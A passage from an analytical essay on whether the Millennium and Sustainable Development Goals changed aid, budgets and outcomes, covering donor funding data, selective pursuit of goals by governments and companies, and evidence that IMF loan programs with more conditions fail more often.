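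McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, reached a much more favorable result by extending each country's earlier trend to 2015 and comparing it with what happened. They used two versions of the trend, one from 1990–2000 and one from 1996–2001, when progress on child deaths was faster. McArthur and Rasmussen (2018) published an updated version. *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, a summary from Brookings, the think tank where they worked, gives a total of 20.9 to 30.3 million additional lives saved.

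The table sets the two studies side by side. The figures for water, sanitation, hunger and poverty come from the 2017 version.

| Topic | When the trend changed, according to Friedman | Result compared with the earlier trend, according to McArthur and Rasmussen |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths | 2000 or earlier | 9.7 to 18.7 million fewer deaths |
| HIV/AIDS | 1997 (prevalence) | 7.7 million fewer deaths |
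| Tuberculosis | 1999 or 2000 (new cases) | 3.2 million fewer deaths |
| Maternal deaths | Not tested | 0.4 to 0.66 million fewer deaths |
| Primary school | Not tested | At least 74 million more children finished |
| Extreme poverty | Not tested | 471 million fewer poor people by 2013 |
| Sanitation | Slowed in some versions | 19 million more people with access |
| Drinking water | Urban access slowed in some versions | 99 million fewer people with access |
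| Hunger | Not tested | 169 million more undernourished people |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. McArthur and Rasmussen describe a case in which annual progress falls in the mid-1990s, starts rising in 1995, and by 2005 settles at twice its old rate. By Friedman's standard, the upturn came too early to be credited to the goals, but by 2015 the country is still far ahead of its old trend. Neither calculation can show whether progress would have kept accelerating after 2000 without the goals. Friedman acknowledges that the goals may have sustained improvements already under way.

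The studies also used different measures and data. For HIV, Friedman used the share of people infected, which is a poor measure of success once treatment keeps them alive, while McArthur and Rasmussen counted deaths. Friedman looked for one pattern across the whole developing world, but McArthur and Rasmussen found that progress sped up most in low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa. Friedman left out maternal deaths, hunger and primary school completion for lack of data. His data ended five years before the goals did, and the UN was still revising its estimates. In 2010 it estimated that child mortality in developing countries had been 66 per 1,000 births in 2009, but by 2015 it had lowered that estimate to 58. With the new data and a corrected weighting, McArthur and Rasmussen found that child mortality in 2009 was about 11% below its old trend, roughly twice the gap that Kenny and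 Sumner had reported.

Much of the apparent gain in McArthur and Rasmussen's estimates depends on a speed-up that preceded the goals, which supports Friedman on this point. Their estimate of children's lives saved falls by almost half, from 18.7 to 9.7 million, when they use the late 1990s as the baseline instead of the whole decade. The lower figure is still large, but it assumes that a five-year trend would have continued for another fourteen years. McArthur and Rasmussen say they did not test whether the goals caused anything. McArthur discloses that he managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the Secretary-General on how to achieve the goals.

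### What else could explain the gains

Rising incomes in China and India don't explain most of the additional lives saved, although they are commonly credited with pulling up the averages. McArthur and Rasmussen attribute about two thirds of those lives to sub-Saharan Africa and only about a fifth to China and India together. For children alone, Africa's share was 73% to 80%, depending on the baseline, according to Brookings' *15 million success stories under the Millennium Development Goals* (2016).

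The pattern is different for income poverty, where India accounts for 225 million of the 471 million people who escaped poverty beyond the earlier trend. Poverty also fell enormously in China, but it was already falling fast in the 1990s, and the decline slowed slightly after 2002. China helped the world meet the poverty target, but there is no sign that the goals steered its behavior.

Economic growth elsewhere could also have helped, though McArthur and Rasmussen point out that this explanation has to account for why the same growth did so much more for some goals than for others. In Africa, the rate of progress on primary school completion rose 25-fold from almost nothing, while across the developing world access to water fell behind its earlier trend. *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, argues that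 if governments and donors had responded as intended, health spending, immunization and access to clean water should have risen significantly and reduced child deaths. It finds that child mortality fell faster after 2000 across 129 developing countries, but concludes that the goals did not change the trend.

New health funds are a more specific explanation. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became standard treatment in 1997, but few people in poor countries could get them until 2003, when the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria made its first grants and the United States launched its own program. HIV treatment accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the lives saved in McArthur and Rasmussen's estimate. If donors created these funds partly because of the goals, the list steered behavior through them, but if donors would have created them anyway, most of the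 lives saved by HIV treatment have little to do with the list. Nattrass's account of the activists favors the second view, though it doesn't rule out that the goals helped somewhat.

Debt relief raises the same problem. Friedman's one clear case of faster progress after 2000 is debt payments, and governments that owed less could spend more on schools and clinics. But the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had started their program for heavily indebted countries in 1996 and expanded it in 2000, when 22 countries benefited. The drafters of the goals may have listed a policy that creditors had already adopted.

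### What the narrow list left out

If the goals did move attention and money, some of it may have come from subjects not on the list. The *Power of Numbers* project commissioned eleven case studies to look for such effects. In the study on schooling, Elaine Unterhalter found that the goal of universal primary education sidelined early childhood education, secondary schooling, adult literacy and the quality of teaching, all of which governments had endorsed in 1990. Gita Sen and Avanti Mukherjee found that the gender goal included only one of the 13 points in the 1995 Beijing platform on women's rights. The indicators could be narrow too. Measles vaccination was an indicator for child mortality, but by later estimates measles caused only about 4% of deaths among children under five.

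Reproductive health is the clearest example. At a 1994 conference in Cairo, governments agreed on a broad program of sexual and reproductive health and rights, which they reaffirmed in Beijing the next year. The Millennium list turned this program into a maternal health goal with a single target, to cut the maternal mortality ratio (mothers' deaths relative to live births) by three quarters. In their case study, Alicia Yamin and Vanessa Boulanger argue that the goal replaced a contested women's rights agenda with a medical one. In ECDPM's *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses*, Fukuda-Parr adds that the goal displaced concerns about choice and dignity.

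Yamin and Boulanger trace several practical consequences. Donors favored separate programs for particular services, such as skilled attendance at births, over support for national health systems. The growing HIV programs generally stayed separate from reproductive health services. Maternal deaths are very hard to count in countries with poor records, so the target encouraged spending on elaborate statistical models while the systems that clinics use for planning were neglected.

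Some other evidence complicates this story. Friedman reports that donor funding for population activities was almost five times as high in 2009 as in 1999. That category includes both family planning and HIV programs, so funding for family planning may have grown much less. Maternal mortality fell faster after the goals were introduced. McArthur and Rasmussen cite estimates for 188 countries in which the annual decline averaged 0.3% from 1990 to 2003 and 2.7% in the following decade. Yamin and Boulanger question how reliable such numbers are. The Cairo agenda was also politically contested, so it might have struggled to get funding in the 2000s even without a list of goals.

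The economist Punam Chuhan-Pole (2014), in *Comments on Synthesis Paper*, argues that the project offers no rigorous evidence that the goals did harm and does not show that other goals would have worked better. She also notes that several studies find the goals had little effect on policy, and asks why the project's findings differ. That finding is the most serious difficulty for the critics, because goals that changed nothing can't have diverted money from women's health. The difference may arise because the project studied global debates and donors, which may have responded more than national governments did. But most of its case studies don't examine what would have happened to the neglected subjects without the goals. Chuhan-Pole also credits the goals with putting poverty at the center of the development agenda and creating demand for better statistics.

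Vandemoortele (2011), who helped design the goals, defends the list but argues that others misappropriated it. The drafters extrapolated global trends to set global benchmarks, but the UN and donors then treated the benchmarks as plans for each country. The UN document that introduced the goals also stated that they should not replace the goals set at the 1990s conferences. If Vandemoortele is right, the harm came partly from treating a short list as complete, and a longer list misread in the same way would still crowd out whatever it omitted.

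### One list cannot isolate length

HIV attracted much more money than hunger even though both were on the same short list, so the list's length can't explain the difference. The multitask model, in which effort follows measurement, doesn't explain it well either, since the hunger target had a number, a deadline and two indicators. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues suggest that hunger and employment lost out because they shared a goal with income poverty, which got most of the attention. HIV had an organized movement behind it, a new treatment and eventually its own funds.

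The agendas of the 1990s offer a rough comparison with a longer list. Together, that decade's conferences produced far more commitments than the eight goals, and child mortality and HIV began to improve faster before anyone condensed those commitments. These early gains could be evidence that a short list was unnecessary, but they could equally be evidence for short lists, because much of the work in those years came from separate campaigns with few aims each. The 1990 children's summit set goals for health, nutrition and education, and the malaria partnership that began in 1998 aimed to halve cases and deaths from a single disease.

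The Millennium list gained four targets in 2005, including universal access to reproductive health, which restored part of the Cairo agenda. Researchers could also check whether these new targets gained attention and the older ones lost it, but HIV funding was rising steeply at the same time, which would make a small effect hard to find. The switch to 17 goals in 2015 is a more promising test because most of the old topics stayed on the list while the number of other topics rose sharply.

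## What changed when the list grew to 17 goals and 169 targets?

Governments quickly adopted the language of the Sustainable Development Goals, but researchers have found few laws or budgets that changed because of them. Donors divided their money among topics much as before, and governments often emphasized goals they were already pursuing. The goals steered behavior less than their supporters had hoped. It is much less clear that the list's length is responsible, because much else changed in 2015 and the shorter list also had a mixed record.

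### How the list got so long

A small group of UN officials drafted the Millennium goals, and many governments later complained about having had little say. At a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, governments decided to write the next list themselves. They set up a working group with 30 seats, which 70 countries ended up sharing, and charities, businesses and scientists contributed too. In July 2014 the group proposed 17 goals and 169 targets. Governments kept both numbers when they adopted the final list in September 2015.

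Critics objected to the list's length before governments voted on it. *The Economist* mocked the draft as "169 commandments", and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, wanted twelve goals at most. The basic complaint was that a government with 169 priorities effectively has none. Some economists proposed a much shorter list, ranked by expected benefit per dollar.

Defenders replied that the narrow Millennium list had pushed aside subjects such as reproductive rights and secondary schooling. They also argued that the goals depend on one another. A drought can undo gains against hunger, and girls who have to fetch water miss school. The UN therefore calls the goals "integrated and indivisible". A list meant for rich countries as well as poor ones also had to include tasks for the rich ones, such as cutting waste and emissions.

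The broader list also contained conflicts. Goal 8 calls for economic growth, which some researchers consider incompatible with several targets on water, climate, oceans and land. The drafters also left the text loose on purpose, so that governments with different interests could interpret it in their own way. That probably made it easier for 193 governments to agree and for each to do as it liked afterward.

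### More change in language than in law

In the largest assessment of the goals' political effects, published in 2022, a team of 61 scholars reviewed more than 3,000 studies, most of them academic articles published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for three kinds of effect. Discursive effects are changes in how people talk, such as references to the goals in speeches and national plans. Normative effects are changes that governments make to laws, regulations and policies because of the goals. Institutional effects include creating new departments, committees and programs or reorganizing old ones. The team called effects "transformative" only when all three kinds occurred throughout a political system.

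They found that the goals had mostly changed how people talked about development. By then 176 countries had presented voluntary national reviews, in which a government reports on its own progress at a UN forum. A few governments had also adjusted their institutions. The Netherlands set up coordinating bodies within central agencies, and Germany promoted exchanges between ministries. But these steps had not yet produced new policies that fit together across ministries. They found little evidence that governments had moved substantial funding toward the goals, at home or abroad, and no strong evidence that the goals had transformed how UN organizations allocate resources. Cities were often more active than national governments.

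Some governments carried on with other plans. Paraguay adopted its national development plan in 2014, a year before the goals, and never merged the two. Under South Africa's energy plan, which came four years after the goals, coal would still supply 59% of the country's electricity in 2030. Both rich and poor countries mostly put the social and economic goals ahead of the environmental ones, in line with their long-standing policies.

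The review could have overstated or understated the goals' effect. Many of the underlying studies assumed that any step toward the goals after 2015 happened because of them. Governments would have taken some of those steps anyway, so the true effect may be even smaller than the review concluded. But the review may also have missed some effects, because it relied mainly on articles in English and had little data on local governments or the poorest countries. Much of the research also dates from the first few years, when new laws and budgets would barely have had time to appear.

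Three members of the team returned to the question in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?* (Hickmann, Senit and Sun, 2026), which introduces seven newer studies. They report efforts to build the goals into national, local and international institutions, which vary widely from place to place. These efforts go somewhat beyond talk, but adopting a strategy or forming a committee is still far from providing a budget. Hickmann and colleagues also describe a backlash, most visibly in the United States under the second Trump administration and in Argentina. Rejecting the whole framework is different from choosing only some of its goals, and a government's reasons for doing so may have nothing to do with the number of targets.

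### Slow progress and weak steering

The latest progress figures are poor. In *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, the United Nations rates 36% of the 139 targets with trend data as on track or making moderate progress. Another 49% are progressing too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network that works with the UN, projects that the world will meet only 16% of the targets by 2030, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since a target can make moderate progress and still miss its deadline.

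Both figures measure compliance, so they don't show whether the world would have missed these targets by more without the list. The United Nations blames much of the shortfall on wars, debt, slow economic growth and climate change, and notes that aid fell by a record 23% in 2025. These problems can undo gains the list helped produce.

The successes are just as hard to interpret. Internet access rose from 40% to 74% of the world's population, but phone companies would have wanted to sell it anyway. The United Nations also reports that 134 countries have met the target for under-five mortality, which is no more than 25 deaths per 1,000 births, but the United States and Germany were already far below that limit when they signed. Spending is better evidence of whether anyone responded to the list, because governments and donors control it directly.

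### Where donors' money went

AidData, a university research lab at William & Mary, has the most detailed figures. Its *Financing Agenda 2030* (Burgess, Custer and Custer, 2023) sorted 2.7 million projects by goal and compared the last six years of the Millennium goals with the first six years of their successors. The projects include ordinary aid, loans on less generous terms and grants from foundations. The researchers trained software on 104,000 projects classified by hand, then used it to classify projects from both periods by their descriptions.

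This method removes much of the relabeling problem. The main official database lets donors tag a project with the goal it serves, but the tag exists only for the newer period, so it gives no baseline. Software that applies the same test to both periods should recognize an old vaccination program under a new name. If donors started writing their descriptions in the goals' vocabulary, the method could overstate the shift toward the goals, but Burgess and colleagues found very little shift.

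In both periods, about a quarter of the money went to activities outside the 17 goals. The share was 29% in 2015, fell to 20% in the first few years of the new goals, and rose back to 28% in 2021. The dip may reflect early enthusiasm. Part of the rebound may reflect missing data, because the United States and Germany hid details of their Afghan projects after the fall of Kabul, which made those projects hard to classify.

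The division of money among the goals was also fairly stable. The table shows selected goals, with percentages of the money that went to any of the 17. (The published text gives the amounts for gender equality in millions, but the percentages imply billions.)

| Goal | On the Millennium list? | 2010–2015 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | 14% ($140 billion) | 16% ($209 billion) |
| Peace, justice and strong institutions | No | 13% ($129 billion) | 11% |
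| Decent work and economic growth | In part | 10% | 12% |
| Gender equality | Yes | 1% ($9.7 billion) | 1.4% ($17.8 billion) |
| Reduced inequalities | No | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Partnerships for the goals | Yes | $35.5 billion | $22.1 billion |

An earlier AidData analysis, reposted by the University of Cambridge, counted only three of the 17 goals as completely new: industry and infrastructure, inequality, and peace and justice. If being listed attracted money, all three should have gained. The share of funding for inequality tripled from almost nothing, but the shares for the other two fell. Oceans, which also became a goal in their own right, received $1.4 billion over six years, while one estimate of the need is $175 billion a year.

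The older topics did not consistently lose funding share either, as they should have if a longer list spreads attention too thin. Health and hunger gained share, as did poverty, although it went from being part of one of eight goals to being one of 17. Education's share fell somewhat, and the share for water and sanitation fell slightly even though the new list promoted them from a Millennium target to a full goal. Donors put extra money into health and poverty during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, so the older topics might otherwise have done worse. Still, a topic's prominence on the list seems to have made little difference to its funding.

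The shift may have been small because the goals described what donors were already doing, as one of the study's co-authors argues in an AidData article. If the list mostly matched existing budgets, a small shift would be expected however many targets it had. Donors had also begun moving away from the Millennium topics about ten years before the new list took effect. The co-author adds that neglected subjects such as the environment and equality did not get proportional increases afterward. This holds up better for the environment than for gender equality, where funding nearly doubled while total spending on the goals rose by roughly 30%.

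Of 89 donors with data for both periods, 33 increased their spending on the goals both in dollars and as a share of their portfolios, while 15, including Denmark and the United States, cut both. Burgess and colleagues note that all 33 donors that increased their spending had written the goals into their core policies. But so had Denmark, which built its development strategy on the goals and then spent $1.1 billion less on them than before, while spending $1.4 billion more on other things. Ten of the 17 goals kept the same largest donor.

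Funding for the poorest countries also fell relative to funding for slightly richer ones, despite the UN's promise to leave no one behind. In 2010, low-income countries received $1.54 in goal-related funding for every dollar that went to lower-middle-income countries. By 2021 they received $1.05.

The best hint that the list steered anyone comes from a comparison within a single goal. One of the 169 targets calls for more scholarships for students from developing countries, but none specifies support for those countries' own universities. *The Impact of the SDGs on Donors' Choices* (Heleta, Cochrane and Al-Mannai, 2025) studied aid to higher education before and after the goals. Scholarship aid grew while aid to local higher education fell, according to a summary by the EAIE (2025), an association for international education. Multitask models predict this pattern of gains for listed items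 and losses for similar unlisted ones, whatever the list's length.

But donors had their own reasons to prefer scholarships, since much of the money stays in the donor's country and supports universities that want foreign students. According to a summary from Education Above All, an education foundation, the study counts students' costs in donor countries as scholarship aid and starts from the theory that donors largely follow their strategic interests. The target may have changed what donors did, or it may have given them a respectable reason to do what they preferred.

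### What governments did with their own budgets

Aid is a small part of what the goals were supposed to influence. Most of the money for schools, clinics and power lines comes from national budgets, and there is less evidence about whether the goals influenced those. Of the 64 governments that submitted voluntary reviews in 2016 and 2017, only 24 mentioned linking the goals to the budget or considering it. In 2018, researchers interviewed officials and experts about eight of the countries that seemed most interested in doing this, including Mexico, Norway and Afghanistan, and about the Indian state of Assam.

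Most of these governments used the goals to describe their budgets. In Norway, each ministry writes a paragraph on how its proposals serve the goals it is responsible for, and the finance ministry gathers the paragraphs into a chapter. Mexico links each budget program to the goals it serves. The researchers also looked at Nepal, which coded about two thirds of its budget by goal but left out defense and general administration. A government can do this without reallocating any money. And a road can count toward the goals on infrastructure or sustainable cities even if it damages forests and the climate.

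Departments in Assam, however, use the goals to win priority funding, and some Norwegian ministries occasionally cite them when they argue for more money. Critics can also use Norway's chapter. A network of Norwegian charities used it to point out that the government had left out the near-halving of its aid for renewable energy. That didn't restore the money, but a list could plausibly gain influence this way, because a government has to describe its budget by goal and outsiders notice what is missing.

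The interviews also suggest that budgets move slowly because most spending continues from the year before, which leaves ministers little room to reallocate it. Governments therefore had trouble acting on new priorities, however many the UN gave them. The researchers repeatedly heard that countries needed to turn the global list into a national plan with a few clear priorities. Finland picked two themes, a carbon-neutral country and careful use of resources, partly because budget documents have a size limit and could not cover all the targets. The list's length does seem to have been a practical obstacle there.

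### Did governments pick what was easy or what they needed?

Selecting goals, as Finland did, might be sensible, or it might be a way to avoid hard targets. In *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, Forestier and Kim (2020) analyzed voluntary national reviews from 19 countries at different income levels to see which goals governments prioritized. Governments prioritized goal 1, on ending poverty, and goal 8, on jobs and economic growth, far more than the others. Forestier and Kim then examined Bhutan and Vietnam to find out why.

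Forestier's earlier thesis, *Prioritisation of SDGs* (2019), distinguishes explicit priorities, which governments set out in development plans, from implicit ones, which show in the policies they design and the projects they carry out. Poverty and growth stood out among the explicit priorities. In past policy trends, no single goal stood out, though the goals related to infrastructure did better than others. So the goals a government names may not be the ones it acts on most.

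Other counts of the reviews rank the goals differently. According to the forum post *Are some SDGs more important than others?*, a 2019 UN analysis found that the reviews discussed goal 17, on partnerships, the most. Goal 17 is also the one whose funding donors cut by more than a third, though some of that cut may reflect fewer debt relief programs. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2021 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* found that the goals on cities, oceans and life on land were among those that 41 countries reported on least. The most neglected targets concerned technology transfer, capacity building and fairer trade. Many of these targets ask rich countries to help poor ones, so a poor country may have little to report.

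GLOBALGOALS's *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs*, a summary from the project behind the study, reports that many countries put poverty and growth first regardless of income. If governments were responding to local needs, their choices should differ with their circumstances. A poor country might emphasize poverty, and a rich one emissions or resource use. The finding counts against the idea that each government picked its worst problem, but it isn't decisive, because rich countries have poor people too and unemployment worries voters everywhere.

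Governments were already pursuing the leading goals. Low cost doesn't explain the choices well either, because ending poverty is among the most expensive goals on the list. In Bhutan and Vietnam, the priorities matched political leaders' long-standing, high-level aims. A target that an adopter would have pursued anyway is convenient even when it is expensive. Choosing such a target is not necessarily cynical and may be reasonable for Vietnam, but it isn't evidence that the list changed Vietnam's behavior.

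GLOBALGOALS warns that even if each country chooses its goals sensibly, almost nobody may work on some of them. The goal on oceans is the obvious candidate for neglect. International organizations have some influence over this because they help governments write their development plans and later decide which projects to fund, so they could favor the goals that countries leave out. But Forestier also found that they can make countries' selection of goals worse by backing only parts of the list themselves.

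Governments and donors were already selective under the eight Millennium Development Goals, when income poverty also got more attention than hunger. The longer list may have made selection easier, but 19 reviews from a single period can't show whether selection became more common after 2015. A better test would be to code national plans from before and after 2015 in the same way.

### Companies and the cheap parts of a list

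Companies have even more freedom with the goals than governments do. The UN wrote them for countries, and a company can mention whichever ones it likes in its annual report. In one survey, 70% of chief executives saw the goals as a powerful way to frame and speed up their companies' work on sustainability. Skeptics accuse companies of "SDG-washing", or using the goals to make business as usual look responsible. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Urbieta and Boiral (2022), in *Organizations' engagement with sustainable development goals*, ask whether cherry-picking by companies and other organizations has become SDG-washing.

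A company's report on its own good works can't settle the matter, because the company chooses what to include. A study of an older and shorter UN list comes closer. The UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. In practice, these principles were optional. Members have to report each year, but the Compact does not verify the reports, and it expels a company only for failing to report several years in a row. For most of the 2000s, a member could report on just two of the four areas.

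*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined the Compact. It used ratings from a firm that scores companies for investors. Each company gets a point for every "strength", such as a recycling program or a human rights policy, and a separate point for every "concern", such as hazardous waste, substantial emissions or a labor controversy. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to earn, since a company can get them with programs that achieve little, and concerns as expensive to fix. Earlier research on environmental ratings supports this distinction, having found that concerns track actual pollution and strengths do not.

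Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than non-members, so Berliner and Prakash subtracted the change at non-members from the change at members over the same years. By that measure, joining was associated with about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns. Members improved in areas where improvement was cheap but got worse where it was expensive. Both results shrank by about a third, but remained, when Berliner and Prakash compared each member with five companies of similar size and profits. In one model, the gain in strengths became too small to distinguish from chance, while concerns still rose, but with weaker statistical support.

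Companies may have joined because they expected trouble, in which case the trouble would have come anyway. To address this, Berliner and Prakash predicted membership from how many other firms in the same industry had joined, at home and in seven other countries. The estimated effects became larger. This method is valid only if other firms' decisions affect a company's record solely by encouraging it to join. An industry-wide scandal would break that assumption, since it could both raise concerns and persuade firms to join. The study also had only 42 members, all publicly traded American firms, so the finding that members got worse is less secure than the finding that they didn't improve on the costly measures.

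Membership may have had some other value, since later research found that Compact members became more responsive to human rights allegations. Answering an allegation is easier than reforming a supply chain, so this finding fits the same pattern, but companies' responses give campaigners a way to press for more.

The Compact has only ten principles and its members still chose the easy parts, so this study can't show that long lists encourage cherry-picking. The results point more toward weak checking as the cause. Berliner and Prakash cite Responsible Care, a chemical industry program whose members did little for the environment beyond what they would have done anyway. The program brought in outside monitors in 2005, and its members then began to pollute less than other firms.

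### What else changed in 2015

If the Sustainable Development Goals did steer less than the Millennium goals, the number of targets is only one of many possible causes.

| What changed | Millennium goals | Sustainable Development Goals | How this could affect steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Mostly UN officials | Governments, in open negotiation | More support, but looser wording |
| Countries covered | Mainly poor ones | All | Aid gives no leverage over rich countries |
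| Subjects | Mostly poverty, health and schooling | Also climate, inequality, justice and consumption | New subjects are more contested, and some goals conflict |
| Data | Limited at first | Missing for half the indicators at first | Outsiders can't see neglect |
| Reporting | UN reports and national reports | Voluntary national reviews at a UN forum | Governments choose what to emphasize |
| Money | Rising aid, debt relief and new health funds | A record fall in aid in 2025 | Less to spend on any goal |
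| World events | A financial crisis in 2008 | A pandemic, more wars and heavier debts | Progress can reverse despite more effort |
| Politics | Broad support from donors | Open opposition from the United States | A major donor leaves the coalition |

Most of these changes would tend to make the newer list look weaker even if it had only eight goals. Some also result partly from its breadth, because a list that covers every government and almost every subject will include things that are hard to measure and that somebody opposes. A shorter list might have been stronger, but the reason would be that it avoided difficult subjects, not that it had fewer items.

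Health comes closest to a fair comparison because it appeared on both lists with numerical targets and established statistics. Its share of aid did not fall when the list grew. But more than half of health aid to sub-Saharan Africa between 2010 and 2021 came from the Global Fund and the American HIV program, which both started under the Millennium goals. Those institutions may have protected health from any competition with the new goals, most of which had no comparable institutions.

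## Do governments comply less when they are asked to do more things?

Loan programs with more conditions fail more often when missing one condition can stop the money, but there is little good evidence that governments do worse on each item when the list is longer. The development goals can't settle the question because too much else changed in 2015. International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans and the European Union's yearly recommendations to its members are better tests because, in each case, one organization gives many governments lists of different lengths and records what they do.

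### Loans with more conditions fail more often

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and pays in installments. Before each installment, its staff review whether the government has met the program's binding conditions. Some set numerical targets, such as a limit on government borrowing, while others require structural reforms, such as selling a state-owned company. If the government misses a condition, the Fund's Executive Board, which represents the member countries, can waive it. If the Board doesn't, the review stalls and the payments stop.

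*Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) followed 668 programs that the Fund approved between 1980 and 2009. It counted a program as interrupted if a review was more than 90 days late (180 days for longer-term loans) or never finished. By this measure, 371 programs were interrupted, and 241 of them (36% of all programs) never resumed.

The researchers then tested whether programs with more binding conditions failed more often. They counted only the conditions in a program's first year, so that later trouble could not inflate the count. In their basic models, raising the number of conditions by one standard deviation (a typical difference between programs) raised the likelihood of a permanent interruption by at least 2.4%. If they mean percentage points, the average risk would rise from 36% to about 38%. Programs also failed more often when the country's foreign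 reserves were low, and less often when the Board waived more conditions. Domestic politics made no clear difference.

The link also appears when Reinsberg and colleagues compare programs within the same country, which rules out lasting differences between countries, such as weak institutions, as the explanation. Conditions on freeing prices and reforming institutions raised the risk of permanent failure, but the total number of conditions still mattered after the researchers accounted for each kind. The link is therefore not only due to long lists containing more of one especially difficult kind of reform.

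### Do the conditions cause the failures?

Long lists and failed programs might still have a common cause. For example, a government with little will to reform might receive more conditions and then abandon the program. Political will is hard to measure, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether the program fails only by changing the number of conditions.

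Their instrument multiplies the number of countries borrowing from the Fund when the program began by the average number of conditions the country received over the whole period. When the Fund has more borrowers, the gap between countries that usually get many conditions and countries that usually get few widens. Suppose one country averages 10 conditions and another averages 20. A rise from 40 borrowers to 60 would widen the gap between them by about four conditions, according to the first model's estimate (0.02 × 10 × 20). If the second country's risk of failure also rises relative to the first's, the method attributes that rise to the four conditions.

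With this method, the estimated effect of one standard deviation more conditions grows to at least 11.5 percentage points, which would raise the average risk from 36% to about 48%.

The key assumption is that nothing else that changes with the number of borrowers affects the two kinds of country differently. The method works if a global crisis raises every country's risk equally, but not if it mainly hurts the countries that usually get long lists. The researchers consider such a violation highly unlikely, but a jump in world interest rates could cause one. It could both send more countries to the Fund and hurt indebted countries most, and the researchers find that countries with heavier debt payments get more conditions. Two other instruments gave similar results, but one of them, the average number of conditions in the same region and year, could have a similar problem. The direction of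 the effect is therefore better established than its size.

### More ways to fail, or less effort?

A loan program resembles an all-required list, so a program with more conditions can fail more often even if the government works just as hard on each one. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions. If a government had an independent 99% chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all 117 only 31% of the time. The finding about failed programs could reflect this arithmetic alone. So could another finding, that programs with more conditions had more unmet ones, because that test counts unmet conditions instead of measuring their share.

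An earlier version of the study, Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2018), also titled *Unimplementable by design?*, found that the Board waived a larger percentage of conditions in programs that had more of them. This suggests that borrowers with long lists did worse on the average condition as well as on the whole program. But long lists may also tend to contain harder conditions. By the mid-2000s the Board was waiving about 30% of structural conditions, compared with less than 5% of conditions about stabilizing the economy.

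Programs often failed, but a government could meet most of the Fund's conditions and still lose its loan. In 1999 borrowers faced an average of 26.3 conditions and implemented 24.2 of them, or 92%, according to the 2018 version. That figure is probably too high, since waivers don't capture every missed condition.

### Why the Fund asks for too much

The Fund's official historian later said of Indonesia's list that "obviously, nobody expected Indonesia to fulfill all 117 of these promises". Reinsberg and colleagues blame such lists on bargaining among the Fund's departments.

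The department responsible for a region drafts the program and usually knows the country best. It sends the draft to departments that specialize in particular policies, which add conditions in their own areas. Each addition makes the whole program harder to complete, but the department that adds it loses little if the program fails. The regional staff could appeal to senior management, but a former head of IMF missions told the researchers that appealing hurts their reputation, so they usually give in. Management and the Board look closely only at important loans. The borrower signs because it needs the money and expects some waivers. A similar process lengthens the UN's mandates, though there governments do the bargaining.

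The evidence for this account comes from a few interviews, the Fund's own documents and two indirect tests. In one test, the link between conditions and failure appeared only when the G7, the group of large rich democracies, was relatively divided, which should give Fund staff more freedom. In the other, it appeared only for loans that management did not hurry to the Board. Both results fit the account, but they would also appear if powerful governments and senior managers arranged more waivers for the borrowers they cared about. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test the mechanism directly.

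They also consider whether staff deliberately ask for more than they expect to get. They reject this explanation because their interviewees did, and because interruptions hurt borrowers. But the Indonesian case fits it fairly well. If both sides know that some conditions don't really count, the written list overstates what the Fund is asking for, and missing some of the conditions is not much of a failure.

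### The Fund's attempts to shorten its lists

If long lists cause failures, shortening them should help. The Fund began trying to cut structural conditions in 2000. Kincaid (2018), in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, a review for the Fund's independent evaluation office, reports that the average stayed at 17 per program per year over the next four years. Donors wanted to use the conditions to monitor their own programs, and some borrowing governments requested conditions to help push reforms through at home. The evaluation office suggested capping the number, but most of the Board considered a cap too rigid.

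Many of the conditions also required little. In a sample of 1,306 structural conditions from 43 programs, fewer than 5% would bring lasting change, such as a reform of the civil service. Others required only steps like preparing or announcing a plan. Even though most of the requirements on these long lists were modest, borrowers met only about half of the structural conditions on time.

In 2009 the Fund went further and abolished the structural conditions that required a waiver if a country missed them. It kept structural benchmarks, which staff consider when judging the program as a whole. The average number of structural conditions per completed review fell from 9.3 in 2003–2007 to 6.2 in 2010–2017, while the share that borrowers met on time rose from 52% to 57%.

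Kincaid points out that the Fund also completed more reviews per year. The number of conditions per program per year did not change. A government may have had fewer things to do before each review but just as many over the year, which weakens the evidence for shorter lists. The compliance figures also leave out programs that were not completed, where compliance was probably worse.

Before 2009, borrowers met benchmarks at the same rate as conditions that required a waiver if missed, even though missing a benchmark did not by itself stop the loan. The threat of losing money may have done little to raise compliance, or staff may have reserved it for harder reforms.

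### Why loan conditions differ from voluntary goals

The development goals are voluntary, so a government that misses the sanitation target doesn't lose an installment. Governments also adopt the goals under less pressure than a government that needs money in a crisis, which can't easily refuse a condition and may accept some it doesn't intend to meet. A long voluntary list is more likely to lead to neglect than to a breakdown of the whole agreement.

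The loan data weakly suggest that the penalty attached to each item matters. When Reinsberg and colleagues added nonbinding conditions to their models, the effect of binding conditions did not change. Nonbinding conditions had no consistent effect, and in the models where they had one, programs with more of them failed less often. The Fund may use nonbinding conditions for less essential reforms, so the two kinds are not directly comparable, but these results give no reason to think that adding optional items to a list reduces compliance.

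### Europe's yearly recommendations

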